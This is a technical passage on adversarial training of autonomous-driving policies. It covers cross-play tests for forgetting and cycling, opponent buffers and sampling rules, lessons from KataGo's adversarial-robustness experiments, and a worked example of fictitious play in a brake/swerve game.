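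Both cycling and forgetting make old adversaries dangerous again. Forgetting can also produce the checkerboard, so the checkerboard doesn't prove that the car's strategies conflict. Suppose the car forgets how to handle hard braking whenever it trains against cut-ins, and forgets how to handle cut-ins whenever it trains against hard braking. The adversary will keep going back to whichever attack the car has just forgotten, even though one policy could handle both.

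Training a new policy on all the saved adversaries together can separate the two explanations. The network and learning algorithm stay the same, and each episode uses an adversary drawn at random, with some ordinary traffic mixed in. The policy should get at least as many episodes per adversary as the original driving phases had. The final step is to compare its collision rate against each adversary with the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the rate for a policy that had just trained against that adversary.

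If the joint policy gets about 5% against every adversary, one network can hold all the skills, and the original run lost some of them by forgetting. If it stays well above 5% against some adversaries, the strategies may conflict, or the network may be too small.

The brake/swerve game shows what a conflict looks like. Tailgaters and blockers each appear in half the episodes, and the policy minimises its average collision rate:

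| What the car can do | What joint training picks | Against a tailgater | Against a blocker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake or swerve, without seeing the attack | Always brake | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus a gentle slowdown | Always slow down gently | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Brake or swerve, knowing which attack is coming | Swerve from a tailgater, brake beside a blocker | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, braking wins because its average is lower, at 0.35 compared with 0.45 for swerving, but the joint policy still fails against tailgaters. In the second row, joint training finds a compromise that alternating best responses never produce. When the joint policy does worse against each adversary than the specialist for that adversary, but has a better worst case than any specialist, the strategies conflict and a tolerable compromise exists.

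Three further runs help to tell a conflict from a lack of capacity:

- Train a larger network on the same adversaries. If the collision rate falls against all of them, the first network was too small.
- Keep the original network and add an input that identifies the adversary. If the policy now copes with all of them, the network had room for every response and the trouble was choosing one in time. A real car gets no such label, but a policy that also receives the last second or two of traffic may be able to work out which attack is coming.
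- Change how often each adversary appears. Under a conflict, one rate falls as another rises. In the first row of the table, the car switches from braking to swerving once tailgaters make up more than 7/12 of the episodes. A small network can show the same trade-off, so this run needs the larger network alongside it.

A joint policy can also fail because it trained too briefly or had an unlucky random start. Repeating the run with several seeds, and training each until its curves are flat, reduces the risk of mistaking such a failure for a conflict.

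### What the test costs

If the true collision rate is $p$, the standard error over $n$ episodes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.7 percentage points for a 5% rate and 1,000 episodes. At 1,000 episodes per pairing, a full 20-by-20 matrix needs 400,000 episodes. If each episode lasts 9 seconds, that is 1,000 hours of simulated driving, and the column of ordinary traffic adds 50 hours. The pairings are independent, so they can run in parallel.

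Most of the diagnosis needs far less precision. With 100 episodes per cell, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points at a rate of 5% and 4.6 at 30%, which is small enough to tell the two rates apart. The whole matrix then takes 100 simulated hours, and the cells that the diagnosis depends on can be run for more episodes afterwards.

There are also ways to run fewer cells:

- The final driving policy against all 20 adversaries takes 50 hours at 1,000 episodes per cell. This shows whether old adversaries are dangerous again, though not when they became so. Adding the column for one early adversary gives the timing.
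- Six checkpoints from each side make 36 cells, or 90 hours. The spacing should be uneven, for example rounds 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20. In the checkerboard, taking every second round would leave nothing but 5s and hide the cycle completely.

*Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* suggests another way to choose adversaries, which is to save them at regular intervals and then filter them into a group with distinguishable levels of intensity, since danger may not grow evenly with training. For a cross-play test, filtering by intensity alone could discard adversaries that should be included, because two equally dangerous adversaries can use different attacks.

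### Separating average skill from cycles

A large matrix is hard to read by eye. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues split a game into a part that a ranking can describe and a remainder that it can't, in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). They start with games such as Go, where both players choose from the same set of policies. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the score of policy $v$ against policy $w$, with $\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v)$.

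A game is *transitive* if every policy has a rating $f$ and the score is the difference in ratings, $\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$. It is *cyclic* if every policy's average score over all opponents is zero, so that its wins against some balance its losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. The rating in the transitive part is a policy's average score.

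Training against the latest opponent works in a transitive game, because a policy that beats the latest opponent also beats all the weaker ones before it. In a cyclic game, a policy that beats the latest opponent may still lose to earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a policy that looks clearly inferior may belong to a cycle that the saved policies only partly cover.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example of a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of their games, the second beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo, the chess rating system, gives each player a single number, and its ratings made the wrong program the favourite in two of these three pairings.

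Driving doesn't fit the 2019 theorem directly, because a driving policy can't take the adversary's place. No cell in the matrix pits D1 against D2, and the smallest possible cycle needs two driving policies and two adversaries. The 2019 paper leaves games with different roles, such as predator and prey, outside its scope. The 2018 paper has a method for comparing agents across a set of tasks, and it carries over if each adversary counts as a task. For a collision rate $C_{ij}$, the split is

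$$C_{ij}=\bar C+a_i+b_j+R_{ij}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average of the whole matrix, $a_i$ is driving policy $i$'s average minus $\bar C$, and $b_j$ is adversary $j$'s average minus $\bar C$. The remainder $R_{ij}$ is what is left of each matrix entry after subtracting these three terms.

In the brake/swerve game, the averages predict a rate of 0.3 for braking in front of a tailgater, and the true rate is 0.6. The remainder is 0.3 in size in all four cells and accounts for 95% of the variation, measured by squared differences from the overall average. A quick check for two policies and two adversaries is to add the rates on one diagonal and subtract the other two:

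$$0.6+0.8-0.1-0.1=1.2.$$

This is the same 1.2 that multiplied $xy$ in the analysis of small gradient steps. If the sum is zero for every choice of two policies and two adversaries, there is no remainder, so each side has a best choice that doesn't depend on its opponent, and best responses can't cycle.

The same calculation on the four invented matrices, leaving out ordinary traffic, gives:

| Run | Share of variation in the remainder |
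| --- | --- |
| Steady progress | 23% |
| Loss against old adversaries | 84% |
| Periodic return | 100% |
| Stalled adversary | 23% |

Even steady progress leaves some remainder, because a policy that already copes with an adversary has little room to improve against it. A large remainder may mean that old adversaries are dangerous again, but forgetting and cycling both produce one. The split describes only the policies saved during the run, while the joint-training test checks whether a better policy exists.

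The amount of cycling can also change with skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with overall strength as the height and the number of cycles at each strength as the width. *JiangJun* (2023) found this shape in more than 10,000 records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycling at middling strength. It also found a cycle among the training checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program. Both studies concern games where the two sides have the same role, but if driving were similar, a run could cycle in its middle rounds and still make progress later. It would then be worth splitting early and late blocks of the matrix separately.

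### What driving studies have tested

A limited search found no driving paper that tests a policy against the adversaries from earlier rounds of its training. Such a test would directly check the claim in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* that alternating training prevents overfitting to one attack.

Several papers fill in a few cells. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car with and without an adversary present, then retrains it and compares the old and new versions against an adversary. It stops after one round, as do Srinivasan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues test each finished policy on 100 held-out scenes, first with the recorded traffic and then with new attacks generated against that policy. New attacks are a good test of a policy's current weaknesses but can miss an old weakness.

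Other papers have larger tables that compare training methods instead of rounds. *RCG* (2025), which uses real crashes to guide its attacks, tests several training methods on several kinds of scenario and averages four training runs per cell. Nie and colleagues put planners into traffic where the trained AWM adversary controls selected vehicles. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses cross-play between policies from different random seeds at the same stage of training, to check that the cars haven't learned conventions that work only with their training partners. It doesn't compare policies from different stages of training.

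*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) improves a pretrained driving model on hard cases, without adversaries, and measures forgetting case by case. It reports 41% less forgetting than reinforcement learning that updates the whole model. Case-by-case results would improve a cross-play matrix too. If two checkpoints each crash in 50 of the same 1,000 scenes, the matrix would show a 5% crash rate for both, even if they had no failures in common.

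The most relevant claim about forgetting in adversarial driving comes from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025). Its method, SAGE, fine-tunes one copy of a traffic model toward aggressive trajectories and another toward realistic ones, then blends their weights to get any level of aggression in between. As the driving policy trains, the attacks become more aggressive, and the chance that an episode contains one rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point. This gradual schedule is meant to keep the policy from forgetting how to drive in normal conditions.

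They trained four driving policies on 300 recorded scenes and tested them on 70 others. The collision rates, in percent, were:

| Training traffic | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | Recorded traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE attacks | 31 | 31 | 33 | 16 | 77 |
| CAT attacks | 37 | 30 | 39 | 18 | 67 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33 | 35 | 29 | 13 | 63 |
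| Recorded traffic only | 44 | 45 | 46 | 23 | 72 |

Each kind of attack is least effective against the policy that trained on it, but the advantage is small. Splitting the three attack columns as above leaves only about 15% of the variation in the remainder, and some of that must be noise. SAGE's policy comes first or second in every column, which is fair evidence that it did not overfit to its own attacks.

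The evidence on forgetting is weaker. Nie and colleagues point to the results in recorded traffic, where SAGE's policy completes the most route and crashes less than the policy trained without attacks. But all three adversarially trained policies crash less than that one. The CAT and rule-based policies complete less of the route than SAGE's and drive more slowly, the rule-based one by about a third. That could be excessive caution rather than a lost skill, so SAGE may have avoided excessive caution more than forgetting. The differences are also small, since the gap between 16% and 23% is about five scenes out of 70.

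The tables compare finished policies, so they can't show forgetting, which is a change in one policy over time. Nie and colleagues also don't report a version of SAGE without the gradual schedule, so the schedule's contribution is unknown. Testing the finished driving policy against attacks from earlier in training would take little computation, because each attack is a saved path for one vehicle. Running attacks from 20 training stages in each of the 70 test scenes would take 1,400 episodes of 9 seconds, or three and a half hours of simulated driving.

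## Keeping earlier adversaries in training

The simplest protection against forgetting is to save old adversaries and keep training against them. This barely changes the training loop. In step 4 of each round, the driving policy trains against the newest adversary in some episodes and an older one in others. How much this helps depends on what is saved, how often each old adversary is used, and whether the next attack resembles any of theirs.

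### How new training overwrites old skills

A driving phase moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the return against the newest adversary, $\psi_k$. Call that direction $g_k$, the gradient of $J(\theta,\psi_k)$, and let $g_j$ be the same gradient for an older adversary $\psi_j$. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_k$ changes the return against the old adversary by about

$$\eta\, g_j\cdot g_k .$$

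A training step that improves the policy's response to cut-ins also improves its response to hard braking if the product is positive, but makes that response worse if the product is negative. The training algorithm has no data to distinguish the two cases, because no episode in the phase contains the old adversary.

At the end of round $j$, the driving policy is close to its best against $\psi_j$, so $g_j$ is nearly zero and the first steps of the next phase barely reduce performance against $\psi_j$. As the weights move further, the loss against $\psi_j$ grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. A short driving phase may therefore preserve an old skill that a long one would destroy.

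A made-up controller with two weights shows the effect. Its braking command is $w_1$ if the gap ahead is closing, plus $w_2$ if the car ahead was already in the same lane. When the car ahead brakes hard, both conditions hold and the right command is 1. When a car cuts in at nearly the same speed, only the gap condition holds and the right command is 0.2. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared error to zero.

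| Training so far | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Command for hard braking | Command for a cut-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard braking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then cut-ins | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Then hard braking again | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Then cut-ins again | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Both mixed from the start | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Training on cut-ins lowers $w_1$, but $w_1$ also supplied half of the braking for the car ahead. The two attacks don't conflict, because the weights in the last row handle both. Even strict alternation eventually reaches them, because each return to hard braking halves the error left by the cut-ins. A real run has many more than two attacks, though, and nothing ensures that the adversary returns to each of them in time.

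Now give the old adversary a share $q$ of the episodes. The step becomes $(1-q)g_k+q\,g_j$, which changes the return against the old adversary by about

$$\eta\left[(1-q)\,g_j\cdot g_k+q\,\lVert g_j\rVert^2\right].$$

The second term is never negative, and it usually grows as the skill declines, because the gradient gets larger farther from the optimum. With a small share of old episodes, the skill therefore tends to decline a little and then level off. If one policy can handle both adversaries, longer training can restore the lost skill.

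### Losing ordinary driving

The policy can forget ordinary driving in the same way, but training against old adversaries won't restore it, because every episode with one is still an attack. Some episodes therefore need to use ordinary traffic. This is easier to supply because the recordings are always available, whereas old adversaries are lost unless someone saves them. A penalty for drifting from the original policy can also protect ordinary driving, but it doesn't protect skills learned later.

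*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) measured a loss of this kind in You Shall Not Pass, a game in which one simulated humanoid robot tries to cross a finish line and another tries to block it. The runner had already faced many opponents, because Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained it against random old versions of the blocker in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker from scratch. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 87% of games, compared with 48% for the normal blocker.

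They then retrained the runner in two ways. Training against only the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal one. Picking one of the two blockers at random for each episode protected the runner equally well and preserved most of its old skill, with the normal blocker winning 57% of episodes. The normal blocker corresponds to ordinary traffic, and the new one to the newest adversary.

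The remaining gap between 48% and 57% may not be due to forgetting. Gleave and colleagues found that hiding the blocker's position from the original runner helped it against the contorted adversarial blocker, which it beat 99% of the time, but hurt it against the normal one, to which it lost 78% of games. They suspect that the runner relied on features that help in normal play but are easy to manipulate. If so, learning to rely on them less would account for some of the gap.

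Neither kind of retraining protected the runners against new blockers. Blockers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first blocker had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them.

Informal experiments with more rounds on the same game gave mixed results. When the runner trained only against the latest adversary, the rewards kept swinging without settling. When it faced the normal blocker in half the episodes, the rewards settled after some early swings. But with five adversaries as well as the normal blocker, the runner mostly lost, and its reward sometimes failed to rise even during its own turn to train. Six opponents may have been too many for a network of that size.

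### An opponent buffer

An *opponent buffer* is a store of earlier adversary checkpoints from which the training draws opponents. A reasonable version for driving works like this:

1. At the end of each adversary phase, save the adversary's weights and whatever else it takes to run it again, such as the scaling of its observations, its acceleration limits and the scenes it trained in.
2. Run it against the driving policy it attacked and a few older ones. Add it to the buffer if it causes collisions, if at least one saved driving policy or a hand-written expert can avoid it, and if its results differ from those of the adversaries already stored.
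3. At the start of each driving episode, choose between ordinary traffic, the newest adversary and the buffer, for example with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. If the buffer comes up, a sampling rule picks one of its adversaries.
4. Run the episode with the stored adversary frozen, update the driving policy, and record whether there was a collision.
5. When the buffer is full, remove the adversary whose results are most like another's.

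The check for different results in step 2 keeps a stalled adversary from filling the buffer with copies of itself. The check works better if it compares results scene by scene, or against several driving policies, than if it compares average collision rates.

Age is a poor reason to remove an adversary in step 5. In the invented run where the driving policy lost its old skills, its final version crashed 28% of the time against A1, the oldest adversary, and 12% of the time against A3. Removing the oldest adversary first would have discarded the one the policy most needed to train against.

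The buffer reruns old adversaries instead of replaying recordings of the driving policy's past experience. Those recordings become outdated because they show what an earlier version of the policy did.

### Policies, trajectories and starting states

As in a cross-play test, a newer car may avoid a stored trajectory just by being somewhere else. Suppose an attacker's path crosses a point 50 m ahead after two seconds, timed to hit a car travelling at 25 m/s. A newer driving policy that cruises at 22 m/s is still 6 m short of that point when the attacker gets there, so they don't collide, even if the newer policy has forgotten how to respond to a cut-in. An attacker controlled by a stored policy could react to the slower car by slowing down and cutting in later.

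By training against a buffer of stored trajectories, the car can therefore learn to be somewhere else at the critical moment. This may be a real improvement if the new speed is generally safer, but it may also be lucky timing that another attacker could defeat by braking half a second later. Shifting the stored path slightly in time, or starting the attacker a few metres further back, makes it less likely that lucky timing will be mistaken for better driving.

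Stored trajectories take little space and need almost no compute to replay. They also repeat exactly, which makes comparisons between checkpoints less noisy. A stored adversary policy was trained against one particular driving policy, so its reactions to a very different one may be useless.

Another option is to save the dangerous situation and let both sides continue from there. The developer of KataGo, a strong open-source program for the board game Go, did this after researchers found an attack that reliably beat it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.08% of KataGo's training games began from hand-written positions based on the attack, and that the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In driving, a developer could save the traffic state two seconds before a crash and restart from it with a reactive adversary. Nearly every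 episode would then take place close to the danger, but the car would no longer practise the earlier decisions that could have avoided it.

### How quickly the practice thins out

A long run collects many old adversaries, and each one gets less practice as the buffer grows. Suppose a driving phase has 10,000 episodes, old adversaries get 20% of them, and the buffer holds 40 copies. Then

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 0.2}{40}=50\ \text{episodes per copy.}$$

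If the car still collides in 5% of episodes against an earlier adversary, 50 episodes contain two or three collisions on average, and about 8% of the time they contain none. This gives the policy little to relearn from, but 50 episodes are enough to notice if the collision rate has risen to 50%.

The practice is also spread unevenly across adversaries over the whole run. Suppose the buffer gains one copy per round and is sampled uniformly. The first adversary appears in all 2,000 buffer episodes in one round, half of them in the next, then a third. After 40 rounds of sampling from the buffer, the first adversary has appeared in about 8,600 episodes, the twentieth in about 1,500 and the fortieth in only 50.

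Fifty episodes per copy can be enough if many copies use the same attack. If 40 copies are split equally among four kinds of attack, each kind gets 500 episodes. But if 37 copies brake hard and the other three each do something different, each of those three attacks gets only 50. Merging similar adversaries leaves more episodes for the rare attacks without making the phase longer.

### Choosing which adversary comes back

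Uniform sampling is equally likely to pick any stored adversary. It doesn't rely on estimates of how dangerous each one is, which could be wrong, but the car spends as much time training against attacks it handles easily as against those it has forgotten how to handle.

A recent window drops the oldest opponents. Bansal and colleagues compared several windows in a sumo game between simulated robots. With $v$ for the number of the latest version, the opponent comes from a random version between $\delta v$ and $v$. Setting $\delta=1$ always gives the latest opponent, and $\delta=0$ covers the whole history. They trained policies with four settings and played them against each other at many points in training. The average win rates, in percent, were:

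| Opponents in training | Humanoid robot | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest only ($\delta=1$) | 25 | 34 |
| Latest fifth ($\delta=0.8$) | 40 | 36 |
| Latest half ($\delta=0.5$) | 63 | 36 |
| Whole history ($\delta=0$) | 35 | 50 |

Training against the latest opponent alone gave the lowest win rate for both the humanoid and the four-legged robot, but the best window of past opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so it is a useless opponent, while an untrained four-legged robot in a small arena is still hard to beat. A driving adversary that hasn't yet learned to stay on the road resembles the untrained humanoid. Bansal and colleagues also attribute the failure of latest-only training to imbalance rather than forgetting, since one side got ahead early and the other never recovered.

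With a moving window and $\delta=0.5$, the adversaries from the first nine rounds are gone by round 20, and nothing then keeps the driving policy from forgetting the skills it learned against them. A test on entry, like the one in step 2 of the buffer, can keep out useless early adversaries without discarding good ones later. The window is still used to sample old opponents, for example in *CompetEvo* (2024), which trains fighting robots whose bodies change along with their policies.

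*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were included to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets all but the narrow set of strategies it needs to beat its immediate predecessor.

The 20% was not uniform. Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and higher scores meant more frequent games. Whenever the current agent beat that version, the score changed as follows:

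$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of past versions, $p_i$ is the chance of drawing version $i$, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each version plays. If the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $x_i$, the expected drop in that version's score per draw is $p_i x_i\cdot\eta/(Np_i)=\eta x_i/N$, which doesn't depend on $p_i$. Scores therefore fall fastest for the versions that the agent beats easily, and it faces them less often. If the agent forgets how to beat a version, that version's score stops falling while the others continue to drop, so the agent gradually faces it more often again.

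The split of 80% newest and 20% older opponents used in Dota 2 can't be used directly for driving. In Dota 2 the newest opponent is a copy of the agent and plays the game normally, but in the driving loop the newest and older opponents are all attackers, so the same split would leave no ordinary traffic.

Prioritised sampling instead calculates each adversary's share from the car's current results. Let $x$ be the collision-free rate against a stored adversary. One rule gives it the weight $(1-x)^2$, which favours the adversaries that cause the most collisions. Another uses $x(1-x)$, which is largest when half the episodes end in a collision. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, used both kinds of weight. For three adversaries with collision-free rates of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, the shares in percent are:

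| Weight | $x=0.95$ | $x=0.80$ | $x=0.50$ | Share of a fourth adversary with $x=0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 33 | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| $1-x$ | 7 | 27 | 67 | 57 |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1 | 14 | 85 | 77 |
| $x(1-x)$ | 10 | 35 | 55 | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of adding an adversary that no driver could avoid. The car's collision-free rate against it stays at zero, so under $(1-x)^2$ it takes 77% of the buffer's episodes. That share rises further as the car improves against the other adversaries, because their weights shrink.

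The weight $x(1-x)$ is zero for the impossible adversary, but also for one that the car has completely forgotten how to avoid, because the collision-free rate $x$ is zero in both cases. The cross-play matrix can distinguish the two cases. If any saved driving policy has a low collision rate against an adversary, that adversary is avoidable and the car should practise against it. Giving every avoidable adversary a minimum share of training keeps those the car has forgotten how to avoid from dropping out permanently, and keeps the estimates of $x$ up to date.

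### Reweighting stored scenarios in driving

In 2023, closed-loop individualized curricula (CLIC) already trained driving policies more often on stored scenarios where the current policy was likely to fail. CLIC predicts the chance of a collision in each scenario and resamples the scenarios accordingly.

Mei and colleagues combine this idea with attacks that keep adapting to the driving policy. They start from 382 recorded training scenes and keep each one along with at most five attack variants of it, so the library holds up to 2,292 scenarios. Every 25,000 simulation steps, a predictor estimates the driving policy's chance of success in each scenario, and training samples each scenario with a weight of one minus that estimate.

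The predictor estimates the success rate without running every scenario, which would be slow. Its inputs are the policy's actions in 149 standard traffic states and the actions the policy would take in states that an earlier version of the policy met in the same scenario. It also uses estimates of how good those actions are, from the policy's own value network and two expert policies. Of the tenth of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% failed.

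Weighting by predicted failure would normally favor attacks that are impossible to survive. To prevent this, Mei and colleagues fine-tuned the attack generator toward trajectories that a rule-based expert could survive when given the other vehicles' future movements. The share of unsolvable trajectories fell from about 4% to 0.1%. A trajectory that passes this check may still be too hard for a car that doesn't know those movements in advance.

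The sampler comparison keeps the same attack generator and changes only how the training picks scenarios. Crash rates, in percent, were:

| How training picks scenarios | Recorded traffic | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 14.8 | 33.3 |
| By fixed difficulty | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| By past results | 14.9 | 35.0 |
| By predicted failure | 11.8 | 31.4 |

The gain in recorded traffic is promising, although the rates vary by one to three points between training runs. Under attack, the two-point gain over random sampling is smaller than the variation between runs. Mei and colleagues also report that the whole method needs 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to reach a crash rate below 16%. Compared with random sampling using the same generator, the reduction is about 19%.

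None of this directly tests whether the policy remembers old attacks, and the library discards them quickly. When a scene already has five variants, the newest replaces the oldest. The chance that an episode generates a new variant rises from zero at the start to 90% at the halfway point, then stays there. An episode lasts at most 90 steps, so the second half of a million-step run contains at least 5,500 episodes and generates about 5,000 new variants or more. That is enough to fill each of the library's 1,910 places more than twice on average. Only a tenth of the episodes in that half use a stored scenario unchanged. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing scenarios of suitable difficulty than for remembering old attacks. Testing the finished policy on the discarded variants would show how much it had retained.

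### Whether remembering is enough

The clearest test of memory comes from Go, where Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. They started with an adversary that won 97% of its games against the original KataGo network but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. It used a "cyclic" attack, a name unrelated to cycling between strategies. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked because KataGo misjudged whether the ring was safe.

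In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It played no new games against older adversaries, but it kept learning from earlier games because it trained on a store of recent games large enough to include some from every earlier round. Recorded games are more useful to KataGo than they would be to many driving algorithms, because KataGo learns to predict the winner and to imitate the moves its search recommended.

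Keeping earlier adversaries in training worked as a way to prevent forgetting. With at least a modest amount of search per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The adversaries beat older versions of KataGo. The table of results looks much like the invented matrix for steady progress and shows no sign of cycling.

The final version was still easy to beat. The ninth adversary, trained after that version, won 59% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 42% even when it examined 65,536. Training that adversary took about a quarter of the computation that went into the final KataGo.

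Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary against the final KataGo, without access to the intermediate versions. They started it from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet discovered the cyclic attack. Trained with 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, it found a cyclic attack of its own and won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The defence had some effect, because this adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The ninth adversary's attack remained much more effective against deeper search.

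All the adversaries from the nine rounds used cyclic attacks too. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, and Tseng and colleagues judge that a human would find every variant about equally easy to defend against. KataGo kept its defenses against the variants it had trained on but did not learn the general rule. Training from saved starting positions had the same weakness. After 17 months of training that included them, the official KataGo network still lost 56% of games to another new cyclic adversary at 65,536 positions per move.

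The nine rounds also weakened KataGo in normal play. The final version lost 66% of its games against the original network with equal search. Self-play made up 82% of its training games, but that didn't prevent the decline. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of general strength in advance, and the result doesn't show whether the decline came from forgetting or from a trade-off between general strength and defense against the adversaries.

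Some adversaries in the experiment also stalled. Those from rounds five, six and eight had fairly low win rates against the policy versions they trained against, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence. The ninth adversary then beat those versions, so they were probably no more robust than the last one.

Driving policies may be easier to defend than policies for Go or the humanoid game. Gleave and colleagues found that their attacks worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots, where the adversary controls 15 of the numbers that its opponent observes, than between humanoids, where it controls 24. A driving adversary that affects only the position and speed of one car controls even fewer. But the robots' bodies also differed between the two games, and a driving policy that works from camera images observes far more numbers. Gleave and colleagues also point out that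 in partly cooperative settings such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable, so a successful new attack proves a weakness only if some driver could have avoided it.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so they suggest that faster attack methods could allow training against a much larger and more varied collection. In driving, methods like CAT already produce attacks with little computation, so the collection could be very large, but its attackers would all follow fixed paths.

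## Fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles

Training against a store of old adversaries protects the car's old skills, but in a game like brake/swerve no single policy works against everything. The car needs a mixture of policies, which the plain loop doesn't produce. *Fictitious play*, which George Brown published in 1951, produces one by having each side play a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies instead of to the latest one. The resulting mixture picks each of a side's own past policies equally often.

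Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the two players update in turn, as in alternating training, whereas nearly all later theory has them update simultaneously.

### Twelve rounds of brake/swerve

The car brakes in the first round. In each round the car chooses first, and the adversary then responds to all of the car's choices so far, including the new one. If the car has braked $b$ times and swerved $s$ times, tailgating would have caused $0.6b+0.1s$ collisions in total, and blocking would have caused $0.1b+0.8s$. The adversary therefore tailgates when $5b\ge 7s$. By the same calculation, the car brakes when five times the number of tailgates is at most seven times the number of blocks. Ties go to braking and tailgating.

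| Round | Car | Adversary | Share of braking so far | Worst-case collision rate of the car's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Brake | Tailgate | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Swerve | Block | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Brake | Tailgate | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Swerve | Block | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Brake | Tailgate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Swerve | Block | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 7 | Brake | Block | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 8 | Brake | Tailgate | 0.63 | 0.41 |
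| 9 | Brake | Tailgate | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 10 | Brake | Tailgate | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 11 | Swerve | Tailgate | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 12 | Swerve | Tailgate | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The first six rounds are the same as in the plain cycle. In round 7 the adversary blocks a car that has just braked, because the three earlier swerves still count for slightly more than the four brakes. The car brakes in 7 of the first 12 rounds, which is exactly the equilibrium share.

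The share of braking then falls to 0.50 after round 14, rises to 0.65 after round 20, and drops to 0.54 after round 24. After round 36 both sides are at exactly 7/12, and the same 36 choices repeat forever. The choices keep cycling, but the swings in the average shrink because the number of brakes is never more than 1⅓ away from 7/12 of the rounds, however many rounds are played.

With simultaneous updates and the same starting choices, the swings are wider. The car's share of braking is 0.80 after 15 rounds and still 0.70 after 46, compared with 0.61 after 46 rounds of alternating updates.

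### Convergence and its speed

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In the brake/swerve game, this means that the highest collision rate any adversary can cause against the car's average and the lowest rate any car can achieve against the adversary's average both approach the equilibrium rate, 0.39. The theorem holds whether the players update simultaneously or in turn, and Robinson remarks that taking turns seems to converge faster in numerical examples.

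Her proof uses induction on the size of the game. If some action was never a best response during a long window of rounds, play in that window was fictitious play on a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds. If every action was a best response at some point in the window, no action's running total can be far behind the others, because each total changes by a limited amount per round. In both cases, the gap between the two sides' totals grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round goes to zero.

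Convergence is usually measured by the *duality gap*, the difference between the worst-case collision rate of the car's average policy and the lowest rate any car could get against the adversary's average policy. Robinson's argument gives an upper bound on the gap after $t$ rounds that is proportional to $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the two sides have $m$ and $n$ actions. For the brake/swerve game, this is $t^{-1/2}$. With 20 policies on each side, it is $t^{-1/38}$, so halving the bound would take $2^{38}$ times as many rounds.

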